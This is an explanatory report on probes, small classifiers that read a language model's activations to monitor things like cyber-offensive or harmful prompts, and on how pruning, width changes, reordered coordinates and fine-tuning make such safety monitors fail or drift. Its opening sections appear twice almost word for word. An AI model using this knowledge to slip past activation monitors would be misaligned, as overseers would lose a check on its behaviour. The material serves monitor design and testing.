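# Why classifiers on neural activations fail when a model's hidden dimension changes, and how models of different widths are compared

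## What does a classifier on activations read, and which changes to a model alter its input?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. The property might be the text's language, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training a probe adjusts only the probe's few weights and leaves the network unchanged.

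Developers train a probe on one particular network, but they often prune networks after training, removing weights or whole components so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. The original network is then the source model, and the pruned network, to which they would like to apply the probe, is the target model. The probe may work on the target as before, run but give worse answers, or fail to run because the target's vectors have the wrong length. The outcome depends on what the developers removed and where in the network the probe takes its input.

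### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector of numbers, and send the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input.

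The vector that passes from layer to layer is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so that after layer L the stream holds

h(L) = e + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where e is the token's starting vector (its embedding), and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer k. Only vectors of equal length add up, so every term in this sum has the same number of entries. That number is the hidden dimension, or width, written d. It is the same at every layer, and nobody can change it in one layer alone.

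Inside an MLP the vectors are longer. Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, has a hidden dimension of 2048, and each of its MLPs expands the 2048 numbers to 8192 before shrinking them back. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, gives the operation, which in slightly shorter notation is

MLP(x) = (xU ⊙ SiLU(xG)) D

Here U and G are matrices with 2048 rows and 8192 columns, D has 8192 rows and 2048 columns, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The 8192 numbers inside the outer brackets are the activations of the MLP neurons, and 8192 is the MLP inner dimension. According to Elhage and colleagues, the inner dimension is typically four times the hidden dimension, but the ratio varies. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, has the same inner dimension but a hidden dimension of 3072.

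A probe can therefore take its input from the residual stream (2048 numbers in this model) or from the MLP neurons of one layer (8192 numbers). Pruning affects these two inputs very differently.

### The probe

The usual probe is linear:

score = w·h + b

The vector w contains d learned weights, and b is one more learned number, so the probe has d + 1 parameters. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by the weight in the same position and adds up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe reports that the property is present. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) lists 897, 2049 and 4097 trainable parameters for three of its linear classifiers, which were trained on models with hidden dimensions of 896, 2048 and 4096.

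Researchers use probes to learn what information a network carries at a given layer. Developers also use them to monitor deployed models, because the model already computes the activations and the probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

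Their simplest probe applies the formula above to every token at one layer near the middle of the model and averages the scores. Their better probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, or give more weight to the tokens that matter most. These more elaborate probes still depend on width, because their first step multiplies the activation by a matrix with one column for each of the d entries, so they can't process an activation of another length.

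A probe remains reliable on a changed model only if the activation vector has the same length and each position still means what it did when the probe was trained. The length is easier to check, because software raises an error if it differs. If the length matches but the contents have changed, the probe still returns a score, and the operator gets no warning that it may be wrong.

### Kinds of pruning

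Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves every matrix at its original size. Structured pruning removes whole components, which makes the matrices smaller. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* that zeroed weights save time only with specialised software or hardware, while smaller matrices run faster on ordinary machines.

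Structured pruning can remove MLP neurons, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), entire layers, or directions of the residual stream. Removing directions of the residual stream, which this report calls residual-stream pruning, reduces the hidden dimension.

Papers use "width pruning" for different changes, only some of which alter the hidden dimension. In Martra's study it means removing MLP neurons, and Huang and colleagues use "widthwise pruning" for removing attention heads and MLP neurons. Neither changes the hidden dimension. But in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) also include removing entries of the residual stream, which they call embedding channels. So the label on a pruned model doesn't show whether an old probe will fit. The hidden dimension in the model's configuration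 file at least shows whether the activations still have the length the probe was trained on.

The table shows how each change, made alone and before any retraining, affects a probe's input. The examples for zeroed weights and widening are hypothetical; the others are real models.

| Alteration | Probe on the residual stream | Probe on MLP neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | Same length; values change after the first zeroed weight | Same length; values change | Llama-3.2-1B with half its weights at zero still has 2048 and 8192 |
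| Removal of MLP neurons | Same length; values change from the first pruned layer on | Shorter in every pruned layer | Llama-3.2-1B: inner dimension 8192 to 4916, hidden dimension still 2048 |
| Removal of attention heads | Same length; values change from the first pruned layer on | Same length; values change | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, pruned of heads and MLP neurons together |
| Removal of layers above the probe | **Identical** | **Identical** | Llama Guard 3 1B, cut from 16 layers to 7 |
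| Removal of layers below the probe | Same length; values change | Same length; values change | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, pruned of its least influential layers |
| Residual-stream pruning | **Shorter** | Same length unless neurons go too; values change | Minitron 8B: hidden dimension 6144 to 4096 |
| Widening of the residual stream | **Longer** | Same length unless the MLP grows too; values may change | A hidden dimension of 2048 raised to 3072 |

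Most of these changes don't affect the width of the residual stream. Only those in the last two rows give a probe on the stream an input of the wrong length.

### Neurons and heads

Martra pruned Llama-3.2-1B without changing its hidden dimension, removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons from every MLP. Removing a neuron deletes one column of U, the matching column of G and the matching row of D. At 40% pruning, the inner dimension falls from 8192 to 4916, so a probe trained on the original MLP neurons has 3276 weights too many. D keeps its 2048 columns at every level of pruning, so the MLP still adds a vector of 2048 numbers to the stream, and a probe on the stream still receives an input of the right length.

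Pruning may still change what the vector contains. Martra compared four rules for choosing which neurons to remove. Even with the best rule, removing only 10% of the neurons raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 54% on one standard test and by 230% on another. With 40% removed, the model had lost factual knowledge, but its score for following instructions had risen from 0.104 to 0.152. Martra ran no probes on the pruned models, so these results don't show how often a probe would err. Since pruning affected abilities differently, though, it would be unwise to guess from a model's average loss of quality how well it still encodes the property a probe looks for.

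Attention heads work in much the same way. Elhage and colleagues show that the output of an attention block is the sum of the heads' individual output vectors, each of length d. Removing a head removes one term from the sum.

The retraining that usually follows pruning shows why the hidden dimension matters in practice. Huang and colleagues removed heads and neurons, then trained the pruned model to reproduce the original's hidden states, using the squared difference between the two vectors as the error. They could subtract the vectors because both had the same number of entries. Muralidharan and colleagues tried a similar comparison on models with a reduced hidden dimension, but first had to learn a linear transformation that mapped the pruned model's hidden states to the original's size.

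### Layers

Removing a layer changes a probe's input only if that layer comes before the point where the probe reads. A transformer computes its layers in order, so the residual stream after layer 7 contains nothing from layer 8. If someone removes every layer above the seventh, a probe at layer 7 receives exactly the same numbers as before, provided it still reads them before any final normalisation that the software applies to the last remaining layer.

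Sawtell and colleagues built safety classifiers on this principle. One of their models was Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta made from Llama-3.2-1B to flag unsafe content. They cut the model off at each depth and trained a linear classifier on the output, using 5,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. The classifier reached an F1-score of 0.96 with 7 of the 16 layers and 0.94 with all 16 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The 7-layer version has 0.69 billion parameters instead of 1.24 billion. Because they trained a new classifier at every depth, their result shows how early the useful information appears. They did not test an old probe on a shortened model, but a probe that reads a layer before the cut would keep working, because the removed layers run after that layer.

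Removing layers below the probe does more harm because it changes the probe's input. The residual stream keeps the same number of dimensions but loses what those layers added, so every later layer also receives a changed input. Layer numbers shift too. If a developer removes six early layers, the old layer 20 becomes layer 14, and a probe still attached to layer 20 reads the wrong layer.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, halved the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B by removing layers 16 to 31. Immediately after the cut, a probe on any of the first fifteen layers would have received exactly the same input as before. They then retrained the shortened model on 94 billion tokens. Such retraining also adjusts the lower layers, so the probe's input would have changed. Every row of the table likewise describes the effect of the cut alone, before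 the long retraining that most released models have had.

### The residual stream itself

Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA made the Minitron models by pruning a larger model, Nemotron-4 15B. To shrink the hidden dimension, they ran 1,024 text samples through the network and scored each embedding channel by the size of its activations in the normalisation layers. They then removed the lowest-scoring channels from the weight matrices of the attention blocks, the MLPs and the normalisation layers. They had to do this throughout the network because every block takes its input from the same stream. The hidden dimension fell from 6144 to 4096 in Minitron 8B and to 3072 in Minitron 4B, while all three models have 32 layers. A probe with 6144 weights therefore cannot take the activations of either smaller model as input.

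Sreenivas and colleagues provide the best side-by-side comparison, since they pruned the same parent, Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Pruned in depth | Pruned in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 4096 | 4096 | 3072 |
| MLP inner dimension | 14336 | 14336 | 9216 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Would a 4096-weight probe run? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both pruned models have about 4.5 billion parameters, but the one on which the original model's probes would not run performs better. It scored 41.2 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 60.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the other scored 16.8 and 58.7. Muralidharan and colleagues had already found something similar. After they pruned a model to about 8 billion parameters and briefly retrained it, it did better when the cuts included embedding channels than when they removed only heads and neurons. Developers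 who care about quality at a given size therefore have a good reason to choose the kind of pruning that breaks probes, and I expect few of them to give it up to keep probes working.

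## What does a classifier on activations read, and which changes to a model alter its input?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. The property might be the language of a sentence, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training a probe adjusts only the probe's own few weights, not the network's.

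A probe is trained on the activations of one particular network. Developers often prune a network after training it, removing weights or whole components so that it takes less memory and runs faster. The network on which the probe was trained is then the source model, and the pruned network is the target model. On the target, the probe may work as before, give worse answers, or fail to run because the target's vectors have the wrong length. The outcome depends on what the developers removed and where in the network the probe takes its input.

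### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and send the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input.

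The vector that passes from layer to layer is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so that after layer L the stream holds

h(L) = e + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where e is the token's starting vector (its embedding), and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer k. Only vectors of equal length add up, so every term in this sum has the same number of entries. That number is the hidden dimension, or width, written d. It is the same at every layer, and nobody can change it in one layer alone.

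Inside an MLP the vectors are longer. Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, has a hidden dimension of 2048, and each of its MLPs expands the 2048 numbers to 8192 before shrinking them back. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, gives the operation, which in slightly shorter notation is

MLP(x) = (xU ⊙ SiLU(xG)) D

Here U and G are matrices with 2048 rows and 8192 columns, D has 8192 rows and 2048 columns, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The 8192 numbers inside the outer brackets are the activations of the MLP neurons, and their count is the MLP inner dimension. According to Elhage and colleagues, the inner dimension is typically four times the hidden dimension, but the ratio varies. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, has the same inner dimension of 8192 with a hidden dimension of 3072.

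A probe can take its input from the residual stream (2048 numbers in this model) or from the MLP neurons of one layer (8192 numbers). Pruning affects these two inputs very differently.

### The probe

The usual probe is linear:

score = w·h + b

The vector w contains d learned weights, and b is one more learned number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by the weight in the same position and adds up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe reports that the property is present. A probe therefore has d + 1 parameters, so its size depends on the model's width. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, trained linear classifiers on several models. Three of these classifiers have 897, 2049 and 4097 trainable parameters, one more than their models' hidden dimensions of 896, 2048 and 4096.

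Researchers use probes to learn what information a network carries at a given layer. Developers use them to monitor deployed models, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

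Their simplest probe applies w to every token's activation at one layer near the middle of the model and averages the results. Their better ones first pass the activations through a small neural network, or give more weight to the tokens that matter most. These probes also depend on the model's width. They start by multiplying each activation by a matrix sized for d entries, so they can't process an activation of any other length.

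A probe needs activations of the same length as those it was trained on, and each position must still mean what it meant during training. Length is easier to check because software raises an error if it differs. If the length matches but the contents have changed, the probe still returns a score, without warning the operator that it may be wrong.

### Kinds of pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero but leaves every matrix at its original size, while structured pruning removes whole components and makes the matrices smaller. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* that zeroed weights typically save time only with specialised software or hardware, whereas smaller matrices run faster on ordinary machines.

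Structured pruning can remove MLP neurons, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), entire layers, and directions of the residual stream. Only removing stream directions, called residual-stream pruning, reduces the hidden dimension.

Papers use "width pruning" for different changes, and not all of them alter the hidden dimension. In Martra's experiments it means removing MLP neurons, and Huang and colleagues use "widthwise pruning" for removing attention heads and MLP neurons. Neither changes the hidden dimension. But Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, also use the term for removing entries of the residual stream, which they call embedding channels. The hidden dimension in a pruned model's configuration file therefore shows more reliably than the label whether an old probe at least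 has the right input length.

The table shows how each change to a model affects a probe's input, before any retraining. The examples for zeroed weights and widening are hypothetical; the others are real models.

| Alteration | Probe on the residual stream | Probe on MLP neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | Same length; values change after the first zeroed weight | Same length; values change | Llama-3.2-1B with half its weights at zero still has 2048 and 8192 |
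| Removal of MLP neurons | Same length; values change from the first pruned layer on | Shorter in every pruned layer | Llama-3.2-1B: inner dimension 8192 to 4916, hidden dimension still 2048 |
| Removal of attention heads | Same length; values change from the first pruned layer on | Same length; values change | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, pruned of heads and MLP neurons together |
| Removal of layers above the probe | **Identical** | **Identical** | Llama Guard 3 1B, cut from 16 layers to 7 |
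| Removal of layers below the probe | Same length; values change | Same length; values change | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, pruned of its least influential layers |
| Residual-stream pruning | **Shorter** | Same length unless neurons go too; values change | Minitron 8B: hidden dimension 6144 to 4096 |
| Widening of the residual stream | **Longer** | Same length unless the MLP grows too; values may change | A hidden dimension of 2048 raised to 3072 |

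### Neurons and heads

Martra pruned Llama-3.2-1B without changing its hidden dimension, removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons from every MLP. Removing a neuron takes one column out of U, the matching column out of G and the matching row out of D. At 40%, the inner dimension falls from 8192 to 4916, so a probe built for the original MLP neurons has 3276 more weights than inputs. But D still has 2048 columns, so the MLP still adds a vector of 2048 numbers to the stream, and a probe on the stream receives an input of the right length at every level of pruning.

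Removing neurons may still change what the vector contains. Martra compared four rules for choosing which neurons to remove. Even with the best rule, removing 10% of them raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 54% on one standard test and by 230% on another. With 40% removed, the model did worse on tests of factual knowledge, but its score for following instructions rose from 0.104 to 0.152. These tests measured the model's output rather than a probe's error rate. But because the effects differed between tasks, it would be unwise to use a model's average loss of quality to guess how well it still encodes the specific property a probe detects.

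Similarly, Elhage and colleagues show that the output of an attention block is a sum of vectors of length d, one from each head. Removing a head drops one term from the sum.

The retraining that usually follows pruning also shows the effect of changing the hidden dimension. Huang and colleagues removed heads and neurons, then trained the pruned model to reproduce the original's hidden states, using the squared difference between the two vectors as the error. They could compute this error only because both vectors had the same length. Muralidharan and colleagues made a similar comparison on models with a reduced hidden dimension, and they had to learn a linear transformation that mapped the pruned model's hidden states to vectors of the original's length.

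### Layers

Whether removing layers changes a probe's input depends on where those layers were. A transformer computes its layers in order, so the residual stream after layer 7 contains nothing from layer 8. Removing every layer above layer 7 therefore leaves the input to a probe at layer 7 unchanged, as long as the probe reads from the same point, before any final normalisation that the software applies to the last remaining layer's output.

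Sawtell and colleagues built safety classifiers from models shortened in this way, including Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta made from Llama-3.2-1B to flag unsafe content. They cut the model off at each depth and trained a linear classifier on the output, using a set of 5,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. The classifier reached an F1-score of 0.96 with 7 of the 16 layers and 0.94 with all 16 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Keeping only 7 layers reduces the model from 1.24 billion parameters to 0.69 billion. Because they trained a new classifier at every depth, their result shows how early the useful information appears. An existing probe would also keep working after such a cut if its layer remains, because later layers don't affect the activations it reads.

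Removing layers below the probe changes its input. The residual stream keeps its width but loses the terms those layers added, so every later layer also receives a changed input. The layer numbers shift too. If a developer removes six early layers, the old layer 20 becomes layer 14, and a probe still attached to layer 20 will read the wrong layer.

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16 by removing a continuous block, and they report a test with layers 16 to 31 removed. Immediately after that cut, a probe on any of the first fifteen layers would receive exactly the same input as before. But they then retrained the shortened model on 94 billion tokens, and this kind of retraining also adjusts the lower layers, so the inputs would no longer match exactly. The same caution applies to every row of the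 table, because each describes only the cut, and pruned models have often been trained at length since.

### The residual stream itself

Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA made the Minitron models by pruning a larger model, Nemotron-4 15B. To shrink the hidden dimension, they ran 1,024 text samples through the network and ranked the embedding channels by their activations in the normalisation layers. They then trimmed the lowest-ranked channels from the weight matrices of the attention blocks, the MLPs and the normalisation layers. They had to trim these channels throughout the network because every block takes its input from the same stream. The hidden dimension fell from 6144 to 4096 in Minitron 8B and to 3072 in Minitron 4B, but all three models have 32 layers. A probe with 6144 weights cannot run on either of the smaller models.

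The best side-by-side comparison comes from Sreenivas and colleagues, who pruned the same parent, Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Pruned in depth | Pruned in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 4096 | 4096 | 3072 |
| MLP inner dimension | 14336 | 14336 | 9216 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Would a 4096-weight probe run? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both pruned models have about 4.5 billion parameters. The one that cannot use the parent's probes scored higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (41.2 against 16.8), and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (60.5 against 58.7). Muralidharan and colleagues had earlier found something similar. After brief retraining, their pruned 8B model predicted text better when the cuts included embedding channels than when they removed only heads and neurons. Developers who want the best model of a given size therefore have a good reason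 to choose the kind of pruning that stops the parent's probes from working.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models from the French company Mistral with hidden dimensions of 5120, 4096 and 3072, each smaller model pruned from the one before. NVIDIA's Minitron keeps a selection of the old channels, so before retraining each surviving position still corresponds to one position in the parent. Mistral instead rotates the whole stream with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and keeps only the leading directions, much as the earlier method SliceGPT does. The difference matters for probes because each position in Mistral's smaller model is a mixture of many old ones.

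According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company also made Llama-3.2-1B, the example used above, from a larger model. It applied structured pruning to Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the result on the outputs of larger models. The hidden dimension fell from 4096 to 2048, so a linear probe trained on the 8B model has twice as many weights as the 1B model's activation vectors have entries.

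## Why does the classifier fail when the hidden dimension changes, and is an equal dimension enough?

A linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B has 4096 weights, one for each entry in the model's activation. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have only 2048 entries, so applying the probe to them causes an error. An engineer could easily remove the error by keeping only the first 2048 weights or by adding 2048 zeros to the end of every activation. The probe would then return a score for every prompt, but the scores would almost certainly be useless.

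A probe works on an altered model only if three things hold:

1. The activation has as many entries as the probe has weights.
2. Each entry means what the entry in the same position meant when the probe was trained.
3. The activation still carries the information that the probe used.

Software checks only the length, so a change of meaning or a loss of information gives wrong scores without an error.

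### A probe with four weights

Take a model with a hidden dimension of four. For one prompt the activation is h = (1, 2, 3, 1). The probe's weights are w = (2, −1, 0, 1), its constant b is zero, and the threshold is zero too. The score is

2·1 + (−1)·2 + 0·3 + 1·1 = 1

This exceeds the threshold, so the probe reports that the property is present.

Now someone prunes the second coordinate, and the activation becomes (1, 3, 1). If the engineer keeps the probe's first three weights, the score is

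2·1 + (−1)·3 + 0·1 = −1

and the verdict reverses. The weight −1 belonged to the deleted coordinate, but it now multiplies the old third coordinate, which the probe used to ignore. The old fourth coordinate used to raise the score and now gets a weight of 0.

Adding a zero at the end of the activation doesn't help. The activation becomes (1, 3, 1, 0), which has the right length, and the score is

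2·1 + (−1)·3 + 0·1 + 1·0 = −1

The last weight times the added zero is zero, which leaves the same three products as before. Padding with zeros at the end gives the same score as cutting off the last weights, whatever the width.

The engineer does better by deleting the weight that belonged to the missing coordinate. The remaining weights (2, 0, 1) then line up with the remaining entries:

2·1 + 0·3 + 1·1 = 3

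The verdict is right again, but the score is 3 instead of 1, because the deleted coordinate had contributed −2. Suppose another prompt gives h = (1, 4, 3, 1), for which the original score is −1 and the property is absent. After pruning, this activation also becomes (1, 3, 1) and scores 3, so the probe wrongly reports the property as present. The two prompts now have identical activations, so no probe that reads only these three numbers can tell them apart, even with retraining. Real networks usually spread information over many coordinates, so deleting one rarely erases a distinction so completely.

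A probe can also fail when the activation keeps its length and all its information. If the model swaps the second and third of the four coordinates, the activation becomes (1, 3, 2, 1). The score is then 2 − 3 + 0 + 1 = 0, which no longer exceeds the threshold, so the probe classifies the activation incorrectly.

In a real model, truncation misaligns nearly every weight. Minitron 8B keeps 4096 of its parent's 6144 channels, and a truncated probe has the right weights only up to the first deleted channel. If the deletions fell at random positions, the first ten channels would all survive less than 2% of the time. Someone who knows which channels were deleted can select the matching weights, but this wouldn't work for the smaller Ministral models, because Mistral rotated the residual stream before shrinking it.

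### Classifiers on related and unrelated models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran into these problems in *REEF* while looking for a way to tell whether one language model descends from another. Developers sometimes fine-tune (further train) somebody else's open model and present it as their own. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model and its fine-tuned descendants should have similar activations, so a classifier trained on the original should work on the descendants but not on unrelated models.

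They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and joined each question to a true or a false answer. They ran these texts through Llama-2-7B and trained classifiers to tell true answers from false ones, using four fifths of the texts for training and the rest for testing. Then they applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the same layer of other models. They tried a linear classifier and three kinds of neural network. The linear classifier gave these results at layer 18:

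| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 80.0% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | Fine-tuned from it | 76.4% |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned from it | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned from it | 74.4% |
| Xwin-LM-7B | Fine-tuned from it | 74.2% |
| InternLM-7B | Unrelated | 50.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Unrelated | 50.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | Unrelated | 50.6% |
| Baichuan-2-7B | Unrelated | 45.1% |

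Zhang and colleagues summarise the accuracy on fine-tuned relatives as approximately 80%, although the linear classifier scored slightly lower. On unrelated models, it did about as well as guessing. Yet every model in the table has a hidden dimension of 4096, since the classifier could not have run otherwise. An equal hidden dimension is therefore not enough.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so each coordinate largely keeps its meaning. An unrelated model starts from different random weights, so nothing makes its 500th coordinate correspond to Llama's. Another possibility, which the experiment can't rule out, is that the unrelated models don't distinguish true answers from false ones at that layer. Training a new classifier on Mistral-7B would have settled this, since success would mean the information was present but arranged differently.

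A probe might read the wrong layer after someone removes layers below it. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues moved the layer-18 classifier to later layers of Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy was 71% at layer 24 and 67% at layer 30, while classifiers trained at those layers reached 77% and 75%. Reading the wrong layer therefore lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, far less than reading an unrelated model did. This makes sense if the residual stream is a running sum, because later layers add to what is already there and don't rearrange its coordinates.

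The researchers gave up on using classifiers to identify models because of two obstacles, one of which was pruning that changes the hidden dimension. The Sheared-LLaMA models, which other researchers pruned from Llama-2-7B, have hidden dimensions of 2048 and 2560, so their activations don't fit a classifier that can only take 4096 numbers.

The other obstacle was deliberate reordering. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the coordinates of the residual stream. If they apply the same shuffle to every matrix that writes to the stream or reads from it, and to the normalisation weights, the model's output doesn't change, but a probe would receive its inputs in the wrong order.

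Zhang and colleagues explain these obstacles but don't report classifier accuracies for either case. They instead use a similarity score that accepts different widths. All four descendants in the table have their parent's full width, so the accuracies of 74% to 76% don't show how well a classifier would work on a pruned descendant, even if someone fixed the mismatch in length.

### Probes moved to a model's successors

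Fine-tuning can be much heavier than the kind that turns a base model into a simple chatbot. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on two successors of each of four base models, whose hidden dimensions ranged from 3584 to 5120. One successor was the chat model that the base model's developer had made from it. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its own larger model, R1. Training on a stronger model's output in this way is a form of distillation, but every successor kept the architecture and width of its base model.

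The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting the word "kill". Tsatsos averaged the residual-stream vector over the last eight tokens of each prompt and trained a linear probe on the base model. He then applied the probe unchanged to the successors, always testing it on types of prompt that were absent from its training data.

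He also measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated between the base model and its successor. He computed each model's direction by subtracting the average activation of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones. The rotation is the angle between the two directions.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Change on the distilled model | Rotation | Change on the chat model | Rotation |
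|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, although the arrows had turned by 17° to 35°. With only 450 prompts, the estimates are quite uncertain. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AUC could have fallen by 0.045 or somewhat more. But the result held in all four families and on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

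### Why the rotation did so little damage

A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along its weight vector w. Suppose w points along the first axis of a plane, and the average activation for unsafe prompts differs from the average for safe ones by (2, 0). In the successor, the difference becomes (2, 1.2). It has turned by 31°, but only along the second axis, so the gap along w is still 2 and the probe's scores don't change.

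The outcome would be worse if the arrow turned without growing, because the gap along w would shrink. Tsatsos calculated how much separation the probe should keep in a simple model where the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds of equal size and only the direction between them changes. Separation is the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within a group. After a rotation by an angle θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor, which is 87% for a 30° rotation.

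Even this loss hardly shows in the AUC. If a probe's scores follow bell curves with equal spread and separation s, then

AUC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose a probe trained on the successor itself would have an AUC of 0.93. Its separation is then about 2.09. Keeping 87% of that leaves 1.81, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.90. An angle that looks alarming therefore costs only about three hundredths.

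On the distilled models, the probes lost even less of the separation than the simple model predicts. For angles of 30° to 35°, it predicts that they keep 82% to 86%, and they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe doesn't use. On the chat models, the share kept was sometimes above the prediction and sometimes below it, so the angle was a poor predictor there too.

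New probes trained on the successors also separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models' own probes did, with AUCs 0.003 to 0.052 higher. An old probe could therefore do worse than a new one on a successor and still match its original performance.

To see whether safety was a special case, Tsatsos built 38 other arrows from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned these arrows by similar amounts. The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of this training, and a large angle doesn't show that safety information in particular has changed.

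### A stable AUC can hide a broken threshold

AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If a change to the model raised every score by 2, AUC would not change, but many safe prompts might cross the threshold. The four-coordinate example had this problem when the matching weights gave 3 instead of 1.

Something similar happened when Tsatsos tested probes on 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 between the base and distilled models. An operator who checked only the AUC would conclude that the probe had transferred well, but users might see many more false alarms. Recalibrating the threshold on the new model is a simple precaution, though it requires some labelled prompts.

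What a probe detects also matters for transfer. A classifier given only the text of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.64, while the four base-model probes ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. So some of what the probes detect there is probably alarming wording, which almost any successor model would still represent. A probe for a subtler property might not transfer as well.

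Other studies have found more damage at an unchanged width. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on original models and applied them to versions given a little extra training to refuse harmful requests. The ordinary probes became clearly less reliable on XSTest. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused no comparable drop. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) had also found that safety fine-tuning harms old probes much more than quantization does.

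It is unclear why a small amount of refusal training hurt the probes more than DeepSeek's 800,000 samples did. Refusal training may act directly on the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which is what these probes detect. But ordinary chat models usually get such training too, and Tsatsos's probes still worked on all four of his chat models. An operator can't reliably predict from the amount of fine-tuning whether a probe will still work, so they have to test it on the new model.

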